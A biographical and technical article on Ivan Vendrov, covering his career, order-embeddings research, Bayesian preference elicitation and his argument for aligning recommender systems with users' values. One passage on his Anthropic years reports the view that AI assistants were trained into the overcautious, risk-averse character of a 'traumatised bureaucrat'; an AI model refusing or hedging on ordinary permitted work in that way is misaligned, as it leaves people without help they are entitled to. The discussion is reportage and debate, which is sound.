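# Ivan Vendrov: machine learning research, recommender systems and writing on AI

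## Vendrov's career and the ideas needed to follow it

Ivan Vendrov is a machine learning researcher and essayist. He studied computer science at the University of Toronto, worked as an engineer at Google and co-founded a company, Omni. He then worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and at Midjourney, best known for its image-generation software. His early research was on how computers can represent the meaning of words and pictures. His later work is about how software that makes choices for people could serve what they value, and how AI might help them cooperate. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is a first-hand account of the company when it had, as he recalls, about forty staff.

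### Basic terms

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence, an image or a user. A program learns the numbers from data. In a film service, for example, it might start with random lists for every user and film, use them to predict which films each user watched, and adjust the numbers slightly after each wrong prediction. After millions of adjustments, films with similar audiences have similar lists. The program can then compare a user with a film by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. With two numbers per list, a user with the list (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.82 against a film with the same list and 0.18 against a film with the list (0.1, 0.9), so the program predicts that the user is more likely to watch the first film. Real systems often use hundreds of numbers, and a single entry seldom has a meaning that people can name.

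Closeness between embeddings is usually symmetric, so if "dog" is close to "animal", then "animal" is equally close to "dog". A symmetric measure cannot express that every dog is an animal but most animals are not dogs. Vendrov's master's work on order-embeddings aimed to represent such one-way relations.

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a user sees from a large collection. News feeds, video homepages and the suggestions in online shops all depend on one. Large services commonly do this in two passes. A fast model, often one that compares embeddings, cuts millions of items to a few hundred, and a slower model then scores and sorts those. The designers decide what the score predicts, such as a click, an hour of viewing, a five-star rating or a weighted mixture. This choice has large effects because users rarely learn what the ranking left out.

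Many commercial services rely on engagement metrics, which are easily counted measures of use such as clicks or time spent. A service can collect them on every visit without surveying users, and where advertising provides the income, they track revenue fairly well. They are a poorer guide to how much users benefit. An hour spent learning the guitar and an hour of scrolling that the user later regrets add the same amount to total time spent, and a model that ranks items by expected viewing time cannot distinguish between them.

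AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want or value. This is hard partly because the goal must be stated in a form that a machine can learn from, and people often cannot put their values into words and sometimes act against them. Developers must also check that a trained system still pursues the goal in situations they never tested. Much of the early writing on alignment was about future, far more capable systems. A recommender that maximises viewing time at its users' expense is a smaller example of the same problem, and such systems are already in daily use. Vendrov discussed them in a 2019 essay on bringing recommenders closer to their users' values.

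### From Saskatchewan to Omni

The fullest list of Vendrov's jobs is in *Ivan Vendrov*, a profile on The Org, a website that compiles career information. The profile gives no dates, and the few that can be established come from other sources, including Vendrov himself.

| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Bachelor of Science with double honours, University of Saskatchewan | None established |
| Master's degree in computer science, University of Toronto | Teaching there in autumn 2014; main paper published in 2016 |
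| Software engineer and senior software engineer, Google | After the master's; exact dates not established |
| Co-founder and chief technology officer, Omni | Very probably before the Anthropic job |
| Member of technical staff, Anthropic | From autumn 2022; end date not established |
| Career break with voluntary work | None established |
| Researcher, Midjourney | Start not established; over by April 2026 |

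The Org is the only source for Vendrov's Saskatchewan degree, but his years in Toronto are better documented. He worked there with Raquel Urtasun and Sanja Fidler on research combining computer vision and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He also taught on a course in the principles of programming languages. The order-embeddings paper, which he wrote with Urtasun, Fidler and Ryan Kiros, was accepted for an oral presentation at the 2016 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference.

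Vendrov then worked at Google. The Org lists two ranks, software engineer and senior software engineer, and projects in both Google Search and Google Research, the company's research division. It does not match the ranks to the teams, so it is a natural but unconfirmed guess that Vendrov began in Search and moved to Research. The research from this period dealt with recommender systems and ways to learn what their users prefer.

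Little information is available about Omni. An undated announcement from Tethics & Chill, an events group that hosted Vendrov at a breakfast talk in New York, describes it as a machine learning company that sought to augment human intelligence by "bringing knowledge directly to thought". The announcement doesn't specify a product, which could have been a search tool that offers information before anyone asks, a note-taking program or something more ambitious. According to The Org, Vendrov was chief technology officer. Neither source names the other founders or explains what became of the company.

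Vendrov almost certainly worked on Omni before Anthropic, though the evidence for this order depends on a single remark. He recalls that he was "still a little burned out from my startup" while he was weighing the Anthropic offer. He does not name the startup there, but Omni is the only company he founded according to The Org and Tethics & Chill. It is unclear from the remark whether Omni had already closed or Vendrov had just left it.

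### Anthropic

Vendrov published his memoir in October 2026 and dates its events to between October 2022 and May 2023. He wrote little down at the time, gives the gist of conversations rather than the exact words, and altered some identifying details. He also warns that emotionally intense moments are over-represented, because he remembers them best and can share them without breaching the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. The memoir is therefore good evidence of why the work dissatisfied him, especially where he quotes his own journal, but much weaker evidence of what Anthropic was like.

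That autumn Vendrov had offers from Anthropic and from OpenAI's governance team, the latter for a two-month contract doing conceptual research alongside a friend. He leaned towards OpenAI, partly because the Anthropic job looked stressful, but a conversation with one of Anthropic's co-founders changed his mind. Vendrov had argued that government would act on AI far too late, so any strategy had to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that they trusted the co-founder. Looking back, Vendrov thinks that was when he decided to join Anthropic.

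A recruiter then asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. He agreed, though he wasn't sure whether the offer depended on it.

Anthropic gives his title, member of technical staff, to both engineers and researchers, so little about his work can be inferred from it. He calls the role junior. Before he joined, he had understood that he could help set the strategy for "beneficial deployment", roughly, choosing socially useful ways to use the models. By November he had concluded that others had already made most of the decisions. The company would pursue uses such as automated customer support, and the revenue would help it raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. When he told his manager that he was not getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours and fit them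 in alongside his other work. He does not name those projects in the memoir passage, and little else about his duties is on record.

Besides the commercial plan, Vendrov had doubts about how Anthropic was training its assistants. The aim was to make them helpful, honest and harmless, and he did not see how this would scale. The usual worry is that people can reward good answers only while they can recognise them, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people judging them. Vendrov does not give his own argument at this point. He does record what counted against his doubts: his colleagues were brilliant, the leadership responded well to criticism, the approach was empirical, and he knew from earlier research that he tended to like his own grand theories too much. In mid-December he still had a gut feeling that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win the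 arguments and resolved to work harder and find stronger evidence.

His colleagues' motives differed too. Someone at lunch once remarked that everyone was there because they were concerned about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A teammate answered that some people simply found the technology exciting and wanted to build with it, and an awkward pause followed. Another time, a co-founder objected to a surprise sushi dinner at the office, saying they were not there to get rich.

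The idea from these months that appears most clearly in his later work came from a Twitter post. The poster, whom Vendrov calls an "LLM whisperer" (someone with a knack for drawing unusual behaviour out of large language models), asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the character of a traumatised bureaucrat. Vendrov thought the companies were meeting demand from corporate customers and governments, which want a hard-working, risk-averse clerk. When the two spoke by phone, the poster said the cause was training, because developers see a model do something strange, call it bad and make sure that it never happens again.

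Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A gentler training method will not change much if customers want the clerk, because the companies will find another way to supply it. But if the clerk is a by-product of the method, a company could change the character and keep its customers. Vendrov gives no evidence to distinguish between the two explanations. In his journal from the time, he admits that he was convinced a world full of such characters would be bad but could not explain why.

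He feared a totalitarian state run by obedient AI bureaucrats. In another call, with a friend of the post's author, he suggested building rivalry into the AI bureaucracy so that power would have several centres. The friend laughed for a full minute. The proposal was barely a sketch, with no account of who would set up the rivals or keep them from colluding.

The CSAuthors bibliography *Ivan Vendrov*, which lists at least twelve papers between 2014 and 2025, includes one from close to Vendrov's time at Anthropic, a 2023 paper on the opportunities and risks of using large language models with Polis. Polis is an online platform for large group discussions. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software then groups people by their voting patterns, in effect turning each person's votes into an embedding. Organisers can see which statements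 divide the groups and which win support across them. The date alone does not show that Vendrov wrote the paper for Anthropic, because publication can trail the work by years. For example, the same bibliography lists a journal article on recommender systems from December 2024, more than two years after he joined the company.

### Midjourney and after

The Org lists a career break, during which Vendrov did voluntary work, between its entries for Anthropic and Midjourney. The break probably came between those two jobs, but without dates this is uncertain.

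At Midjourney Vendrov worked on collective intelligence, the ability of a group to work things out better than its members could separately. According to Tethics & Chill, the aim was to build AI tools that help people understand each other and "cooperate voluntarily at scale". This is quite different from image generation. The announcement mentions no product or experiment, so it is hard to judge how far the work got. The aim does fit Vendrov's earlier worry, at Anthropic, about AI as the staff of an overbearing state. The announcement for the New York breakfast includes the question of how to prevent a "bureaucratic AI State-God". Tools for voluntary cooperation would be one alternative, since people who can reach agreement among themselves have less need for an authority to impose it.

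The Org still lists Vendrov at Midjourney. Tethics & Chill introduces him as formerly of the company, and its breakfast had taken place by April 2026, so The Org's entry is out of date. At the breakfast, Vendrov asked for views on a proposed "Applied Organic Alignment Lab". *Full-Stack Alignment*, a December 2025 paper in the CSAuthors list, covers a related subject, aligning AI systems and institutions together.

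In late 2026, Vendrov is publishing essays on the Substack *Nothing Human* and recording conversations with AI safety researchers, including Richard Ngo and David Dalrymple, about whether something like wisdom can emerge in language models. Neither The Org nor Tethics & Chill lists an employer for him after Midjourney.

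## Research on representing meaning and preferences at Toronto and Google

Vendrov used embeddings in Toronto to represent what words, sentences and pictures mean, and at Google to represent what people like.

### Captions as abstractions of images

In *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015) proposed that words, sentences and images all belong to a single partial order, with the most general concepts at the top. For example, a photograph of a woman walking her dog in a park sits below the caption "woman walking her dog", which sits below "woman walking" and then "person". The relation between a photograph and its captions runs one way, because the same captions also fit many other photographs. Vendrov and colleagues treated it as the same relation that links "dog" to "animal", or a sentence to whatever follows from it.

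Most systems of the time learned to place a caption close to its image, using a symmetric measure such as Euclidean distance (the length of a straight line) or cosine similarity (based on the angle between two lists of numbers). Other systems learned an arbitrary relation between pairs, so they had to learn from data alone that if a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal, a poodle is an animal. Vendrov and colleagues built that rule into how their model compared pairs.

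In their method, embeddings have no negative coordinates, and x lies below y when every coordinate of x is at least as large as the matching coordinate of y. This is called the reversed product order. Larger coordinates therefore mean a more specific concept, and the origin, where every coordinate is zero, lies above everything else and stands for the most general concept possible. The poodle rule holds because if x is at least y in every coordinate, and y is at least z, then x is at least z.

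Learned embeddings rarely obey such a rule perfectly, so the method needs a measure of how badly a pair breaks it:

E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squares of the positive entries of y − x. It is zero exactly when x lies below y.

Suppose "dog" has the embedding (2, 1) and "cat" has (1, 3). Taking the smaller number in each position gives (1, 1), a point above both that could stand for "mammal". Taking the larger gives (2, 3), a point below both that could stand for "dog chasing cat". Checking whether a dog is a mammal means subtracting (2, 1) from (1, 1), which leaves (−1, 0) and a penalty of 0. The reverse subtraction leaves (1, 0) and a penalty of 1, so a mammal need not be a dog. For "dog" and "cat", the penalty is 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, so neither is a kind of the other.

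Those last two penalties add up to 5, the squared straight-line distance between the points, and the same holds for any pair. The order penalty is thus only the part of the squared distance that breaks the order. In the trained models, the smaller-number and larger-number operations matched abstraction and composition only roughly, and the evidence for that is a handful of picture examples.

### Three experiments

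The first experiment used WordNet, a database that records which English concepts are kinds of other concepts. It contains 838,073 such pairs among 82,192 concepts, counting indirect links such as cat to organism. Vendrov and colleagues withheld 4,000 pairs for testing and used most of the others to train a 50-number embedding for each concept. They made false pairs by replacing one member of a true pair with a random concept. The model distinguished true pairs from false ones with 90.6% accuracy.

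The baseline, which involved no learning, accepted a pair if a chain of known links connected the two concepts. It scored 88.2%, since most of the withheld pairs could be deduced that way. The model's gain of 2.4 points is modest, but neither a symmetric version of the model nor one that learned an arbitrary relation matched the baseline. Random false pairs are also fairly easy to reject, so the test is a weak measure of how well the model handles near misses such as "dog" and "feline".

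The second experiment used COCO, a Microsoft collection of more than 120,000 images with at least five human-written captions each. An existing image-recognition network turned each image into a list of features, which the model converted into an embedding. A second network processed the caption word by word. Given a caption, the system ranked 1,000 test images by penalty. The correct image came first for 37.9% of captions, compared with 36.3% when cosine similarity replaced the order penalty.

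The third experiment tested inference between sentences on SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. An order can express only whether one sentence follows from another, so the researchers merged the last two labels. Their model reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for a baseline using skip-thoughts, sentence embeddings trained on a large body of outside text.

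| Test | Order-embeddings | Symmetric version | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, accuracy | 90.6% | 84.2% | 88.2% (chains of known links) |
| COCO, correct image ranked first of 1,000 | 37.9% | 36.3% | 32.6% (best earlier system) |
| SNLI, two-class accuracy | 88.6% | 79.3% | 87.7% (skip-thoughts) |

The symmetric column gives the fairest test of the idea, because the rest of the model is nearly the same. Order mattered a great deal for WordNet and SNLI, where the task is to judge a one-way relation, but much less for finding images. Most of the lead over earlier COCO systems came from better image features, which the symmetric version also had.

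Two further tests on COCO looked at why order helped. One clearly showed that the direction of the order matters when a model uses one. When the researchers reversed the hierarchy and put images above captions, the share of captions with the correct image ranked first fell from 37.9% to 12.3%.

The other test used the 100 pairs of captions for the same image that differed most in length. A symmetric model must place a short caption and a detailed one close to the same image, and therefore close to each other, even though they have little in common. Under the order penalty, the short caption can be far from the image as long as it stays above it in the ordering. For these captions, the correct image had an average rank of 6.4 with order-embeddings and 9.7 with cosine similarity, a much wider gap than on the full test, where the ranks were 8.1 and 9.0. For one short caption about a child with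 headphones and a laptop, the correct image ranked 286th with cosine similarity and 24th with the order penalty. For a long caption of the same image, cosine similarity did slightly better, ranking it 4th instead of 8th.

To keep the COCO and SNLI models from fitting the training data too closely, the researchers forced every embedding to have length one, which also limited what the models could learn. Two different embeddings of equal length can never be perfectly ordered, because one would have to be at least as large as the other in every position, and since the numbers are non-negative, that would give it a greater length. Some penalty therefore always remains. This doesn't harm rankings, which depend only on which penalties are smaller, but it means the models learned an asymmetric measure of similarity rather than a true hierarchy with a most general concept at the top. The researchers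 also proposed a single order containing words, sentences and images together, but they trained a separate model for each task and left the unified one to future work.

### What became of ordered embeddings

Later models soon achieved higher retrieval scores. *VSE++* (2017) retrained order-embeddings and a symmetric model with a better training rule, which concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong answer. The correct image came first 42.3% of the time with the order penalty and 40.1% without it, so order-embeddings kept their small advantage. With a stronger image network, trained further on the task, the symmetric model reached 52.0%. Wehrmann, Mattjie and Barros (2017), in *Order embeddings and character-level convolutions for multimodal alignment*, kept the penalty but replaced the text network with one that reads individual characters. They reached 37.5% with fewer than half as many parameters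 for handling text, which suggests that the original result did not depend on its particular text network.

Researchers kept building on the idea of an ordered space after the scores were surpassed. One line of work replaces points with boxes. An order-embedding in effect assigns each concept the entire unbounded region below its point, so any two regions overlap, and the model cannot represent the fact that nothing is both a dog and a cat. Boxes are bounded on every side, so two boxes can be fully separate, or one can enclose the other. Boxes also have volumes, and *TaxoBell* (2026), on adding new concepts to existing taxonomies, uses the share of one box that lies inside another as a probability. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) applies boxes to the instructions people give language models, placing a detailed request inside a more general one.

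Another line of work uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of branches in a tree grows similarly with depth, so a large hierarchy fits with little distortion. General concepts belong near the centre and specific ones farther out. Each concept has a cone opening outwards that should contain the more specific concepts that fall under it. The cone plays the same role as the region below a point in an order-embedding.

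Whether trained models use this geometry is in dispute. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined seven released models from three families that match images with text. In all seven, the embeddings lay so close to the centre that the space was almost flat, with distances distorted by at most 2.2%. The cones were so wide that nearly anything fitted inside, so a low rate of violations did not show that the models had learned an order. The researchers also compared true pairs of general and specific items with shuffled ones, and detected no ordering particular to the true pairs. That test could reliably detect only large effects, of about 13.5 percentage points, so the models may still have learned a weak hierarchy.

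*ARGENT* (2026) describes a related collapse, in which general concepts drift towards the centre and their cones widen until they cover half the space. Its proposed remedy raised scores by about one point.

This resembles a problem that Vendrov and colleagues pointed out in 2015. A model trained only on true pairs can remove every penalty by putting all concepts at the same point, so they also trained on false pairs. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise train their hierarchy on false pairs in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, which credits the 2015 paper for the partial order. They also separate similarity from generality, which earlier hyperbolic models had mixed. Pulling a caption and its image together makes them similar, but it also reduces the difference in distance from the centre that marks one as more general. In their system,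 AURORA, similarity depends only on direction. One item counts as more specific than another if it lies farther out, and the more their directions differ, the farther out it must lie.

AURORA correctly named the objects in 41.5% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection, without training on its labels. ARGENT reached 37.6%, and a version of CLIP, the widely used symmetric design, reached 32.5%. These were small research models, so the figures do not measure what the best image systems can do. AURORA also differs from its rivals in several ways, and the audit by Kim and colleagues, published three months earlier, does not cover it. AURORA's result is the best current evidence that an explicit order helps, but the evidence that the curved space itself is responsible remains weak.

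### Choosing the next question

At Google, Vendrov turned to preference elicitation, which means choosing questions whose answers reveal what a user wants. When a recommender system has no data on a new user, such questions are an alternative to waiting for clicks. People tolerate only a few, so each should reveal as much as possible. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) addresses how to find the best question when there are millions of items to ask about. Craig Boutilier, one of the paper's four authors, had studied elicitation since the early 2000s.

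The method scores items by comparing user and item embeddings in the usual way. A new user's embedding is unknown, so the system keeps a probability distribution over possible embeddings, initially based on earlier users' tastes. A typical question is which of two items the user prefers. After each answer, the system gives more weight to the embeddings that would have made that answer likely.

To compare questions, the researchers used a standard criterion, expected value of information. It is the expected quality of the best recommendation after the answer, minus the expected quality of the best recommendation the system could make now. Suppose a user is equally likely to love comedies or dramas, and would rate the right kind of film 10 and the wrong kind 0. A third film would get a 6 either way. Without asking, the system should recommend the third film, for an expected rating of 6. If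 it asks "comedy or drama?" and gets a reliable answer, it can recommend a film the user would rate 10, so the question is worth 4. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, the expected rating is 8 and the question is worth 2. A question about the user's favourite actor is worth nothing if no answer would change the recommendation, however much the system learns about the user.

The difficulty is the number of possible questions. A million items make about 500 billion pairs, and to value even one pair the system must find the best recommendation for each possible answer. Vendrov and colleagues avoided the search by temporarily letting the question contain imaginary items:

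1. Draw a sample of possible users from the current distribution.
2. Start with two imaginary items, which can be any lists of numbers, and estimate how each sampled user would choose between them.
3. Calculate the value of the question, then adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that raises it. Repeat many times.
4. For each possible answer, find the real item that the system would then recommend, and ask the user to compare those real items.

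The last step uses the recommendations that each answer would lead to, rather than the real items closest to the imaginary ones, because those could differ only in ways that give the system no useful information. An earlier theorem by Paolo Viappiani and Boutilier supports this choice. If users answer without error, replacing the items in a question with the recommendations that its answers would lead to never makes the question worse. If users make occasional errors, the possible loss is limited.

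All the tests used simulated users, who answered according to known preferences with some random error. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended item was than the best one. On artificial data with 5,000 items, one version of the new method needed five questions to cut regret from 10.45 to 1.0, while three older shortcuts needed seven. On film ratings from MovieLens, it needed six questions to remove about 90% of the regret, as did most of the other methods, though a very simple one needed only five. On book ratings from Goodreads, its first questions were worse than those of the older methods until the researchers changed how they chose the starting items.

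The clearer gain was in speed. With a million books, 500 sampled users and five items per question, the fastest version took 1 second to find a question, against 17.6 seconds for the main older method the researchers timed. With only the 1,682 films of MovieLens, the older method was much faster, at a few hundredths of a second. The new approach is therefore useful mainly for very large catalogues, where it finds questions of similar quality quickly enough for a live conversation.

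People often cannot compare two films because they haven't seen them, so the paper also covers questions about single features, such as whether they prefer comedy or drama. The new method found better questions of this kind than a simple step-by-step search when each option had one feature, but the simple search did better with longer lists of options and several features. One informative feature in the researchers' example was "predictable", though they noted that people who like predictable films would probably not describe their taste that way.

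*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig et al., 2022), which Vendrov and Boutilier co-authored, addressed this problem of personal language. The researchers started with a recommender trained only on ratings, plus a modest number of tags that users had attached to films. For a tag such as "funny", they looked for a direction in the embedding space along which films become funnier. If they found none, they concluded that the tag had little to do with what people enjoy. They could also detect when groups of users meant different things by the same word, and give each group its own direction. When a user asks for something "less violent", the recommender can then adjust its suggestions to what that user means by "violent".

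Google researchers have since brought this kind of questioning into conversations with language models. In *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), again with Boutilier, used gradients to find questions with high expected value of information. A language model then rewrote the exchanges as natural dialogue. The researchers tested whether another model could use a dialogue to tell a film the user would like from one the user would not. It was right 51.5% of the time without the dialogue, about as good as guessing, and 61.3% after seven turns. When the dialogue came from two language models chatting with no set method for asking about preferences, it was right 56.6% of the time after seven turns. The users were simulated here too, so these results don't show how well real people would answer such questions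 or whether they would tolerate them.

Vendrov and nine co-authors also built a simulator for testing recommenders, *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), because records of past behaviour cannot show how users would have responded to different recommendations. Researchers can give the simulated users hidden interests and levels of satisfaction that change with what they are shown, and can add content makers who respond to the audience they get. In one demonstration, the recommender learned to maximise the total time users spent, and good recommendations gradually drew users towards topics with better material, though with somewhat less immediate appeal.

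## The argument for aligning recommender systems with users' values

A recommender that asks better questions helps its users only if the company behind it wants to act on the answers. In May 2019, Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. A "cause area" is a problem they might devote their careers or donations to. The post argued that getting recommenders to serve what users value was one of the best things a programmer or product designer could work on.

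### The premises

Vendrov and Nixon thought engagement metrics were only weakly correlated with what users care about. Yet thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of the world's computing power were going into raising them.

The second premise is that better alignment would benefit users directly, mainly in three ways. A recommender could follow a user's extrapolated volition, which is what the user would want with more information and time to think. It could need less supervision from users. Facebook, for example, let people rank particular friends higher in their feeds, but almost nobody did. It could also lower the risk of severe harm, such as showing someone traumatising or extremely manipulative material.

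One of their example systems would send users a monthly summary of how they had split their time between politics, sports, entertainment and education. Users would set the split they wanted, and the recommender would steer towards it. Users would have to think about their preferences only once a month, when they weren't scrolling.

The authors considered their premise about AGI the strongest. They expected recommenders and far more capable systems to share several technical problems. Both must withstand manipulation, which recommenders already face from intelligence agencies and from companies trying to raise their websites' rankings. Both must also learn what people want from ordinary language and a limited amount of good feedback, explain their choices, and ask when they are unsure. Because billions of people use recommenders, researchers could discard bad ideas much faster there than in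 the small simulated worlds common in alignment research. Chatbots have since let developers learn from millions of users too, so recommenders are no longer unique in this advantage.

Vendrov and Nixon opened their argument with warnings from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, and from a former Facebook vice president.

### The estimate

Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. Vendrov and Nixon used a round total of 2.4 billion hours a day, which is equivalent to 100 million people using these services around the clock, or 100 million user-years every year. If aligned recommenders would make that time 1% better, the loss from not having them is 1 million QALYs a year (a QALY is one year of life in full health).

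The number of hours is the reliable part of this calculation. The authors called 1% conservative but cited no measurement for it, and they said the true loss could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller, which gives a range of 10,000 to 100 million QALYs.

Vendrov and Nixon estimated the benefit to AGI alignment using figures from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which had put the scale of the AGI problem at 3 billion QALYs a year and estimated that doubling the effort on it would reduce the risk by about 1%. They guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment, and from this they took a risk reduction of 0.01 to 0.1%. Multiplied by 3 billion, that gives 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as the direct benefit. They rated the AGI benefit somewhat higher on 80,000 Hours' scoring system, at 23 to 26 points against 20 to 23 for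 the direct benefit. Climate change scored 20 on that system and AI risk 27. Vendrov added a note that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

The value of the work also depends on why companies hadn't already done it. If aligned recommenders were both profitable and easy to build, someone should have built them. The authors argued that the research was too hard and risky for any one company, and that its results would be a public good, which companies have little reason to pay for. They compared it to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Google didn't invent or fund but quickly built on. On this view, aligned recommenders would arrive eventually anyway, and outside researchers could only make them arrive sooner. The median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would make them arrive three years sooner. They gave a roughly 30% chance that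 their model of the world was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

They also described how success could do harm. People who came to trust an aligned recommender might hand more decisions to AI, even if the methods behind it stopped working in more capable systems. The same methods could make products more addictive, since a system that can reduce anger can also increase it. And a partly aligned recommender might suppress justified anger, for example about a genocide, because it had learned to avoid upsetting its users.

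### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, reviewed the essay's evidence for its claim that recommenders harm relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalise people. Two of the four links were to news articles, which Shah ignored on principle. The third was to a paper about what users believed Facebook's algorithm did. The last was about phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why recommenders should be blamed rather than, say, email. He was not convinced either way about whether there was a major problem.

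Vendrov conceded the point, calling the evidence "quite weak and speculative". He said he had come round to this view over the past year and wished he had labelled his uncertainty better. The essay now has a correction near the top, dated 18 October 2021, with a comment that the main argument does not strongly depend on those harms. That is fair for the AGI premise, but the estimate of 1 million QALYs still assumes that users are losing something.

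Shah also argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a given change would help or hurt. Vendrov thought this was closer to the crux, and replied that some changes would probably be good even if recommenders were doing no damage. He suggested optimising for what users think of their recommendations on reflection, letting them state their wishes in plain language, and opening the systems to outside researchers. Shah answered with ways each could go wrong. A model trained on too few considered judgements might recommend terrible things that its training data never covered. People asked to reflect might strip out all the "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using the service. Others might use a plain-language interface to find endless proof that their political opponents are awful.

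They also disagreed about how much recommenders resemble the systems that worry alignment researchers. Shah saw the core of the alignment problem as AI that deliberately makes plans in new situations, which in his view recommenders do not do. Vendrov said that companies train a small but growing share of recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. He said these recommenders could carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah thought most of them were better understood as repeating what had worked in the past. If Shah is right, lessons from recommenders transfer less well and the guess of 1 to 10% is probably too high.

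An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised the more practical difficulty of measuring alignment. People surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, the engineer argued, so in that basic sense the system is already aligned. Few users rate anything. They may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and if recommending the documentaries makes more of them cancel, it is unclear which preference is the real one. Other readers proposed surveys, or a minimal standard under which a recommender is aligned if its users are better off with it than without it. Neither proposal settles what to do when survey answers conflict with cancellation rates.

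### Evidence from real feeds

Researchers have since compared feeds with what users say they value. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in those posts, on a scale from −1 to 1, so people mostly followed accounts that suited them. The correlation with the values that X's algorithm promoted was −0.15, which means the algorithm was picking the posts that suited people less from the accounts they had chosen. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero, and slightly positive in a repeat of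 the study.

This supports the first premise, at least for X, but it also shows that "engagement" is too broad a term. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers have not yet tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what people say they want to see. In the study, 806 users rated tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and from a chronological one. They liked the engagement-based selection slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Re-ranking the same tweets by the users' own ratings reduced anger and partisan hostility, but the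 drop in hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the other political side. This is the kind of side effect Shah had in mind, though a real service might avoid it, since the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank.

An experiment that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* went further and changed what people saw in their feeds. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts. Another added reliable news. The results, averaged over all five, were small and mixed:

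| Outcome | Change compared with the normal feeds |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards own party and the other party, on a 100-point scale | Down 1.5 points |
| Well-being | No effect found |
| Users' reported experience of the platforms | Slightly worse (0.038 standard deviations) |
| Time on Facebook | Down 0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | Down 0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | Up 0.32 minutes a day |

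The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change to the phone apps might do more. The rankings were also designed to improve relations between political groups, not to serve each user's own goals, so this was not a test of recommender alignment as Vendrov and Nixon defined it. The results still show that a well-meant change can improve one outcome while worsening another.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports no significant effect on well-being among 4,965 users assigned to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed did shift towards conservative positions on some issues. A 1% difference in well-being could easily be too small for surveys like these to detect, so the 2019 estimate is neither confirmed nor refuted, but Shah's doubts about which changes would help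 have held up well.

### Values engineering

Several rankings in that experiment relied on a method that its lead researcher, Jonathan Stray, had described years earlier with Vendrov, Nixon, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collected cases in which companies had changed large recommenders to serve a value other than engagement. A 2020 workshop version lists only Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell. According to a footnote in the 2021 version, Vendrov and Nixon's employer had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions, for reasons the footnote does not give.

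Clickbait is the simplest case. Recommenders that maximised clicks rewarded sensational headlines, so companies including Yahoo and Facebook began to track how long people stayed on a page before coming back. Such simple measures miss a lot, and most large services moved on to classifiers, programs that learn to recognise clickbait from human-labelled examples.

Other cases involved values that are harder to define. Spotify treated a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. Twitter tried to measure "healthy conversation". Researchers at Telefónica found that a health app improved well-being more when it matched its suggestions to the user's personality, for example by recommending social activities to extroverts. Facebook changed its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", but had published nothing about the outcome by the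 time of the paper.

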